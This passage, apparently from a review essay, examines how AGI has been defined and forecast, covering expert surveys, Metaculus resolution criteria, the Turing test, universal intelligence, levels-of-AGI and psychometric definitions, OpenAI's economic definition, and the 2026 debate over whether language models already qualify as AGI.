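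The newest large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss asks about the size of AI's effect. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results in November 2025, from a panel that it questions repeatedly. The median expert expected AI to have an effect comparable to that of a "technology of the century" by 2040. This question avoids the problem of defining AGI, but people can also disagree about which technology deserves that title. The 2023 survey remains the usual reference for dates of HLMI, and its answers are now three years old.

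### Two exact questions on Metaculus

Forecasting websites need stricter definitions than surveys do, because someone eventually has to decide which forecasts were right. Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI, each with written resolution criteria. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020, and the harder one opened that August.

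The easier question sets four tests for a single system:

- It must pass a fairly undemanding version of the Turing test, of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition.
- It must do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only by using common sense.
- It must score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam.
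- It must learn to explore every room of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, thought in February 2026 that GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test requirement, GPT-3 the Winograd requirement and GPT-4 the SAT requirement, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single system that passes every test. The Atari test may also remain unmet for reasons that have little to do with ability, since an AI company gains almost nothing by teaching its best model to play a 1980s game.

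Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a copy of the harder question, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same four requirements. The system must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine and can send it text, pictures and sound. It must control a robot that can assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75 per cent, and it must solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

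The criteria also require the system to be "unified", which is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs bundled together. For example, the system should be able to report on its progress while it builds the car.

Even these criteria leave room for judgement. The administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration can replace the model car. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. But the judges would be deciding whether a robot had built something equivalent to a model Ferrari, a much narrower question than what intelligence is.

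In the second half of 2026, with both questions still open, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one, so changing the definition moved the date by a little over three years. The uncertainty within each question was larger. For the harder one, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036. If both distributions were roughly normal and a reader considered the two definitions equally likely, the choice between them would account for only about 10 per cent of the variance, by the formula given earlier.

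The date for the harder question has also moved back and forth while its target stayed the same. In a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 2030. It had moved to June 2033 by the end of October 2025 and back to 2030 by the second half of 2026. In 2020, Sarma and colleagues put the median much later, at about 2070.

Other answers on the site are hard to reconcile. Forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one. Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, and adding medians is only a rough calculation. A disembodied system might also become superintelligent before any robot could build the Ferrari. But some forecasters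 may be ignoring the criteria and answering according to their own idea of AGI, as some of Grace's respondents may have done.

Meeting the criteria would probably not convince many people that AGI had arrived. Every test on the harder list, except perhaps the model car, takes hours at most, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to run a six-month project or learn a new job from its colleagues. A system might also answer some of the exam questions from memory. The questions appear to come from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training.

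The criteria could also exclude a system that many people would call AGI. A program that did all office work as well as people but could not control a robot would fail. So would a system that was trained to refuse dangerous questions and was identified as a machine in the Turing test because it refused one.

In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that resolves Metaculus' harder question will not be general enough to count as AGI. The number means little, because very few people have traded and the outcome depends on whether the person who wrote the market feels comfortable calling the system AGI. But the market does illustrate how making the target exact shifts the dispute from whether AGI has arrived to whether the test was a good one.

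Sarma and colleagues also think that forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions, because platforms have to narrow AGI to something they can verify, and a narrower target is usually easier to reach. Comparing the 2030 date on Metaculus with the 2047 date in Grace's survey therefore mixes a difference in targets with differences in who answered and when.

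### How much of the disagreement definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues have fairly good evidence that definitions explain part of the disagreement about timelines. They distinguish between when a capable system first exists, when people use it widely and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. After factories began to adopt electricity, for example, it took two to four decades for productivity to rise across American manufacturing.

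They also cite the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts as a sign of how much definitions matter, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest because the two definitions are so similar. Their other example is a set of exercises held in 2024, in which participants played out a crisis over AGI and recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

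They cite no study that measured how much experts still disagree when they use the same definition. They base this part of their conclusion on their account of what the two sides argue about. Some researchers believe larger versions of current systems, with modest improvements, will be enough for AGI, and expect it between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Others believe current methods lack something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect, and the most sceptical of them expect AGI in the 2050s or later. McCarthy raised much the same question in 2004 when he asked whether "more of the same" would do, and a definition of AGI does not answer it.

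Sarma and colleagues describe two other disputes, about how quickly AI will spread through the economy and how quickly it will improve after reaching human level. These have less to do with the date of AGI. Someone who expects slow economic change can agree with a technologist about when the first capable system will exist. The two may appear to disagree only because they are predicting the dates of different events.

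They also consider that the field may not yet have agreed on what counts as evidence, a condition the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described in young sciences. If so, two researchers could accept the same definition and the same test results and still draw opposite conclusions about how close AGI is. More data might not resolve their disagreement until someone found a better way to think about intelligence.

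The clearest example of disagreement about an exact target comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In 2025 it asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize and an established procedure for judging solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent. Two years earlier, the researchers in Grace's survey had thought it would take 27 years for a machine to have an even chance of being able to solve such a problem without human help. Differences in definition can hardly explain the wide spread in the panel's forecasts, because all the experts were forecasting the same well-defined event.

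## Attempts to define AGI exactly, and the case that none can succeed

Researchers have no accepted procedure, like the one for judging Millennium Prize solutions, for deciding whether a machine is AGI. They have proposed tests and definitions since 1950, but each one either misclassifies some machines or doesn't fully specify how to judge them.

### Turing's imitation game

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman in another room answer a judge's questions in writing, and the judge has to say which is which. The man pretends to be the woman, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing asked how well a machine would do in the man's place. In most later versions, the judge only has to tell a machine from a human.

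Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was meaningless, but he still forecast how well computers would play the imitation game. He wrote that in about fifty years, a computer would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. Because he gave a time limit and a score, people could see by 2000 that he had been too optimistic.

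Hayes, who later called the date of human-level AI an unanswerable question, also objected to Turing's substitute. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI. The machine passes when the judge finds no difference, but that may only mean the judge asked the wrong questions. They cite research showing that American women used a wider range of colour words than men. A judge who knew this might catch a player who had fooled everyone else, and researchers could always discover another clue of the same kind. The game therefore has no fixed point at which a machine has succeeded. It can't measure partial progress either, because a player who slips up in a tenth of his answers will nearly always lose.

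Judges' expectations also change. Some people found Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, quite human, but by the time of the Loebner competition, judges instantly spotted programs that resembled it. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, polished paragraphs. The difficulty of the test itself therefore changes as judges learn, much as McDermott's mileposts moved as researchers learned more.

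A machine can fail the Turing test by being too capable. A program that can multiply huge numbers instantly has to hide this ability to pass, and one Loebner winner made deliberate typing errors and corrected them at human speed. Hayes and Ford wrote that passing would require "an artificial con artist". They compared the test to judging aircraft by whether an observer could mistake them for birds. All planes would fail because they can't land on a branch, even though some can fly at three times the speed of sound.

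A forecaster can make the forecast exact by fixing the judges, the time limit and the number of games, as Metaculus partly does, but the forecast is then about whether a machine can imitate a person.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later worked on a measure that didn't refer to humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula:

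Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set called E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game.
- E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
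- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight. If one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 15, their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768. Perfect performance in the second therefore adds about a thousandth as much to the score as perfect performance in the first.

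Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs may run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. E also contains infinitely many environments. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by testing simple AI agents on a random sample of short programs, but the result depended on the programming language they chose.

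The formula does not mark a human level anywhere between 0 and 1. One could try to find it by testing people in a sample of environments, but many of these would be streams of symbols unlike anything people deal with, and different people would get different scores. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer could run, some choice of language gives it almost the highest possible score. Whether a person ranks above a machine could therefore depend on the language chosen.

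The measure could also rank the wrong agent higher. A program slightly better than people at very simple puzzles might outscore them even if it could not run a household, because a household takes far more bits to describe and so counts for much less. A forecast that a machine will pass the average human on this scale has a precise meaning once someone has chosen the language, but nobody could check whether it came true.

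François Chollet, another AI researcher, also looks beyond performance on particular tasks, but in a way people can test. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. The latest version of his ARC-AGI puzzles measures whether a system can complete an unfamiliar game and how many actions it needs. The number of actions matters because two systems can complete the same game after very different amounts of experience, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows.

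Chollet's test for the arrival of AGI is harder to apply. He holds that AGI will exist when nobody can create tests that are easy for humans but impossible for AI (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*). One such test would show that AGI had not arrived, but people might fail to think of one only because they lacked imagination. Hayes and Ford found the same weakness in the imitation game.

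### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. Their paper *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", rates a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. They reject the Turing test partly because language models already pass some versions of it, and because it often shows only how easy people are to fool.

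| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
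| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A level below these covers systems that involve no AI, such as a calculator. To count as general, a system must meet a level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), note that the systems of about 2024 were still "Emerging AGI" on this scale.

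Forecasters can use the grid to say which level they mean, but not yet to determine when a system has reached it. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must master and whether any are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent. A system that passed 85 of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI under an 80 per cent threshold but not under a 90 per cent one. Morris and colleagues also want testers to keep adding tasks, so forecasters would have to say which version of the list they used.

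Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to having only two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they think generality comes in degrees and propose five levels, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. In the original grid, a program that handles 40 kinds of office work has to share a column with either a chess computer or a system that can do almost anything.

The human standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its Thai with that of Thai speakers and its programming with that of programmers. If the list of tasks covered dozens of languages and professions, no ordinary adult would count as "Competent".

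### Ten abilities from psychology

The grid doesn't specify which tasks count. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) provide a list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To make the definition testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many kinds of tests and seeing which scores tend to rise and fall together.

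One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and based their ten domains on the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
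| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domains divide into smaller tests. Memory retrieval, for example, gives 6 points for fluency, with tasks such as listing uses for a pencil, and 4 points for not making things up. One question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Neither model earned any of those 4 points.

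In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models were available. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition describes tasks instead of prescribing fixed questions. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals, so a forecast based on the score would also have to name the grader.

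The total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 but gets nothing for long-term memory storage. Such a system would forget everything it learned on the job, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection to simple averaging, which lets exceptional strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would not allow this. It would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, because each has a zero for memory storage, even though simple averaging shows the score doubling in the two years between them.

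Tests designed for people may also measure something different in machines. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when given a written description of each puzzle instead of a picture. The lower scores with pictures apparently came from misreading the images rather than from poor reasoning. The definition also includes a test of memory for short lists of digits, which McCarthy had considered revealing in a child but almost worthless in a computer.

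The phrase "well-educated adult" is also misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus, musical judgement or European history.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, start from the same idea and also list ten abilities, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each ability, they would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms, rather than combining the results into a single total. They would measure speed separately.

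The two definitions also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with any tools built into it, such as a search engine, though they admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as a workaround that hides a poor memory. A model that looked up every fact correctly could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. Both definitions are much more exact than "human-level AI", but applying them to the same series of machines could still give different arrival dates.

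Even people who endorse a definition may not keep to it. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus, a co-author of the psychometric definition, later based his argument on a different list of ten requirements.

### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI without reference to psychology, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, one could list the kinds of work people pay for, weight each by its market value, and check whether machines do more than half of the total better than people. This resembles Nilsson's employment test, with "most" as the threshold.

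OpenAI's charter does not say whether its definition of AGI includes physical work. Morris and colleagues suspect it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. The charter also doesn't say which humans the machines must outperform. Morris and colleagues match the definition to their "Exceptional" level, which requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but "outperform humans" could also mean beating an average worker.

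Market value is also an unstable measure, because automation changes prices. Suppose people pay for work worth $100 billion a year, and machines outperform them at $60 billion of it. The machines then count as AGI. Now suppose competition between AI companies cuts the price of the automated work by 90 per cent, to $6 billion, while the remaining $40 billion stays the same. Machines now outperform people at only 6/46, or 13 per cent, of economically valuable work, so they no longer count as AGI, although none of them has become worse. Using the prices of a particular year would avoid this, but the charter does not specify one.

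Morris and colleagues see two other problems. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. And legal or social barriers may keep a machine from doing valuable work it is capable of. They would judge a machine by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

OpenAI also adopted a stricter economic test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount December 2024 press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than intelligence. But as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A more intelligent system might also fail the test because competitors had driven down its price.

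### Values in the definitions

Some critics think these definitions fail for the same reason. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that people who call something intelligent are both describing and evaluating it. Health is another thick concept. When we call someone healthy, we describe their body and also judge it to be in a good state, so people who value different things may disagree about who is healthy.

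They find such judgements throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition ranks paid work above other work, so it gives no weight to looking after one's own parents. A definition that leaves out physical tasks treats mental work as more important. Morris and colleagues state a neutral-sounding aim, a common language for comparing systems, but they also say that tests should reflect what people value, including artistic and social value. The psychometric definition gives speed as many points as reasoning, and no experiment could show that these weights are right. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable.

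*Unsocial Intelligence* also revives an old criticism of intelligence tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Statistical analysis can show that people's scores are correlated, but several causes could produce the same correlation. A definition of AGI based on such tests has the same problem, and it is worse for machines, whose abilities may not be connected in the way human abilities are.

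The argument shows that nobody can discover the correct definition of AGI just by studying machines, but not that forecasts using a particular definition are meaningless. Governments make a value judgement about what a decent life requires when they set a poverty line. Once they have set it, the number of households below the line is a matter of fact, and an economist can forecast it. People who think the line is too low can dispute its importance and still accept that the forecast came true.

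A stronger version of the criticism is that the argument over definitions will never end. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts, including art and democracy, "essentially contested", meaning that people who use them properly can keep disagreeing about how to apply them, however much evidence they share. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to AGI, on the grounds that the concept of general intelligence is used to express approval, has many parts and changes as new cases arise, and that rival users know others use it differently. The paper predicts that better evidence about what machines can do will not settle the dispute.

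It leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One is that the rivals recognise a common example from which their concept derives. The obvious candidate is the human mind, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the only existing example of general intelligence. But Dietrich and colleagues doubt that humans have general intelligence, because people have failed for generations to solve problems they recognise, such as how to live together in peace.

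To show how much the choice of definition matters, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or efficient learning. The claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so another assessor might get different results.

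The paper's remedy is to examine who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system has met it and who may change it. This matters most when a contract or law depends on whether a system counts as AGI. An AI company that can decide when its own system qualifies could abuse even an exact definition.

Contested concepts, like vague ones, still have clear cases, so Gallie's idea does not make forecasts meaningless either. People have argued for centuries about what democracy means, but a forecast that a country will be a democracy in 2040 is false if by then a general has abolished elections and jailed the opposition.

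### Should AGI be the goal at all?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) go further and recommend that researchers stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that the goal makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers promise a system that can do anything and postpone deciding what it should do, for whom, and how anyone would test it. They also think the goal encourages vague experiments, hides value judgements, rewards whatever is fashionable or profitable, and excludes people whom AI will affect.

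They would replace AGI with many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, but doubt that it would be enough. People want AGI as a goal largely because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The word also has such strong associations that people will keep attaching their hopes and fears to it, however carefully researchers define it.

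Dietrich and colleagues object to the aim of copying human intelligence. They argue that people differ so much in memory, imagination, motivation and other abilities that there may be no coherent "human intelligence" to copy. They also object on moral grounds, because a machine with enough human psychology to think as people do might be able to suffer, and people would probably treat it as a slave.

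They want researchers to build machines that complement people and make up for their weaknesses. They argue that people rarely solve problems alone, because they rely on notebooks, computers and one another. This makes any comparison between machines and humans difficult. If people may use the AI system they are competing against, it can outperform them only when their contribution makes the result worse. If they may not use any tools, the machine is competing against people working in a way they almost never do. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same external tools, while Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task.

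These are serious objections to AGI as a goal, but they have less force against forecasts, because people can forecast an event without wanting it, as seismologists do with earthquakes. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI has particular reason to want to know when somebody might. The illusion of consensus can affect surveys, as the phrase "most professions" showed, but that is a reason to define what is being forecast, whether or not it is a good goal.

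### Stating a definition instead of agreeing on one

Forecasters can reply to all these critics that they only need to state what they mean by "AGI", not find its correct definition. Philosophers call such a statement a stipulative definition. For example, a rental contract can state that "working day" excludes Saturdays, and the tenant and landlord can then count the days without agreeing on what work is.

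Khoja, who helped write the psychometric definition, has made a forecast of this kind in his article with Hiscott. He gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja added when the publisher reposted the article that newer models had made him more confident. The threshold also excludes the example of a system that scores 90 and has no long-term memory. Each domain is worth 10 points, so any model scoring above 95 must have more than half the points in every domain.

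This forecast has content, whatever anyone else means by AGI. The critics' strongest arguments do not undermine it, because Khoja can accept that his definition reflects values, that others will always dispute it and that researchers should pursue something else. Someone would still have to appoint a grader, but that is a practical problem.

The difficulty comes when people use the forecast to answer a different question. Khoja and Hiscott begin with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had said that AGI was about a decade away. They acknowledge that he may not have had their definition in mind, yet they conclude that AGI is likely to arrive much sooner than the "decade-long timelines" of others in the field. Their forecast contradicts Karpathy's only if he also meant something like a score of 95. He might accept their date for that score and still think the AGI he meant will take ten years.

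If AGI were defined as a machine that beats the world chess champion, it would indisputably have arrived in 1997, but people worried about AGI would learn nothing from that date. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that an exact concept meant to replace a vague one should stay fairly close to it and be useful for some purpose. The chess definition is exact but meets neither requirement.

The psychometric definition is much better, but its usefulness depends on what people want to know. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They distinguish AGI from AI that could start a pandemic, AI that could do all AI research without human help, and AI that does almost every job better and more cheaply than people. They say some of these could arrive before AGI and others after it. A government preparing for mass unemployment or an engineered virus would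 therefore need to know more than when a model will score 95.

It would also need to know how likely the feared event is if a model reaches the score, and how likely it is if none does. Suppose two officials accept Khoja's 80 per cent chance that a model will reach the score by the end of 2030, and both want to know whether machines will be able to do half of all office jobs by then. Both put the chance of this at 10 per cent if no model has reached the score. If one has, the first official puts it at 50 per cent and the second at 90 per cent. The first official's overall estimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 per cent, and the second's is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. They agree about what AGI is and when it will probably arrive, but only the second thinks the change they are preparing for is more likely than not.

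## Whether AGI has already arrived: a test of the objection

In 2026 several researchers and executives announced that AGI had arrived, while others said that it was years away or that nobody could ever build it. They were mostly judging the same few language models, so their dispute helps test the objection that "AGI" has no definite meaning. If they disagree because they have different beliefs about what the models can do, experiments could settle the dispute. If they agree about what the models can do but still disagree about whether the models are AGI, that is evidence for the objection.

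### The argument that language models already qualify

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the AI researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on both philosophy and data science, wrote it and answered yes.

They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They set no pass mark. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but they thought people could recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence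 and a pocket calculator doesn't. McCarthy had made a similar point, that we can name people who have climbed Everest without knowing exactly where the mountain begins.

According to Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen and colleagues thought a machine could have general intelligence even if it made mistakes, was ignorant of some subjects, worked quite differently from a brain and didn't outperform people. Chen said that critics who expect AGI to know everything are confusing it with superintelligence, since no individual person knows everything either.

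Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In an experiment reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. The second, expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and did not require the third because hardly any humans reach it.

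They also answered several standard objections. The last column of this table shows what someone who rejected their answer would still be disputing.

| Objection to language models | Answer from Chen and colleagues | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| They have no bodies | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent | Whether physical skill is part of general intelligence |
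| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that gave accurate answers would be intelligent even if it only spoke when asked | Whether autonomy is part of general intelligence |
| They have no model of the physical world | Having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different | What counts as a model of the world |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in a year | Whether learning quickly is part of intelligence |
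| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too, and newer models do it less | How often models do it, and how often is too often |

Testing the models would help with the last dispute, and perhaps a little with the one about the physical world, but not with the others. Chollet, for example, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so he could accept every fact about how language models learn and still reject the answer about the chess master.

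### Replies about the models and replies about the word

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make both kinds of objection. Their factual claims are that current models are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up, check and correct their work. They cite medical research in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, but gave unstable answers after small changes to the questions. This suggests the models had learned to do well on the test without learning all of the medicine.

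Factual claims like this can quickly go out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work for days on projects that would normally involve several occupations, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The article adds that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Two people could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether Astra "struggles with long tasks".

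Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also object that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that some people later weakened it to mean high scores on tests. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, also thinks the once technical term has drifted from its earlier meaning. But the term's early history provides no single standard to go back to. Gubrud and, separately, Goertzel's circle introduced the term, and Goertzel never thought it was exact. The formal definition by Legg and Hutter that the reply cites is a definition of intelligence and includes no threshold for AGI.

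One of their experiments shows how facts and definitions can get mixed up. People and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Developers can measure this overconfidence and might fix it. But the reply also concludes that matching human behaviour isn't enough for intelligence if the underlying process differs, and no improvement in the models' answers could refute that.

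The philosopher Edward Feser relies entirely on this second kind of argument. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he argues that the definition used by Chen and colleagues is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a definition based on performance can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would let a miner "prove" that pyrite was gold. Feser believes that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another. In his view, computers only imitate this, as stage magicians imitate magic, and imitating it better wouldn't make them intelligent. His post doesn't name any specific behaviour that computers will never manage because they lack intelligence, and a reader asked under it whether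 there was one.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in a comment on Daily Nous that an enormous look-up table could, in principle, contain a suitable reply to everything a person might type. It would pass any conversational test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin still treats behaviour as evidence, but he thinks that what we know about how computers work should affect what we infer from their answers. Similarly, a shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but should look harder after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing imitations. The look-up table shows that behaviour alone can't define intelligence. It doesn't show that today's models lack intelligence, because no real model is simply a table of this kind.

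Daniel Story, another commenter there, pointed out an inconsistency that may be the most awkward problem for Chen and colleagues. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say it should include controlling a body, as humans can, they call that requirement biased towards humans. They could avoid the inconsistency by limiting the definition to tasks that don't involve movement, but they would then have to defend that limit, since movement requires a good deal of perception and planning.

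*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, objects to the question of whether AGI has arrived rather than to the commentary's answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This is close to Sloman's view that minds don't fit on a single scale.

Philosophers who replied to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* gave answers ranging from "this has been true for more than two years" to "absolutely not". These commenters are not a representative sample, but many had followed the subject closely. One compared the question to asking whether aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock are playing a game. Some people would say yes because the aliens do it for fun, and others would say no because it involves no choices. They could watch the aliens for years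 without settling the question, because the word "game" had worked well enough for existing pastimes and nobody had needed to decide whether it covered staring at a rock.

### The "sparks" of 2023

A similar dispute had followed the release of GPT-4 three years earlier. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and described it as an early form of AGI.

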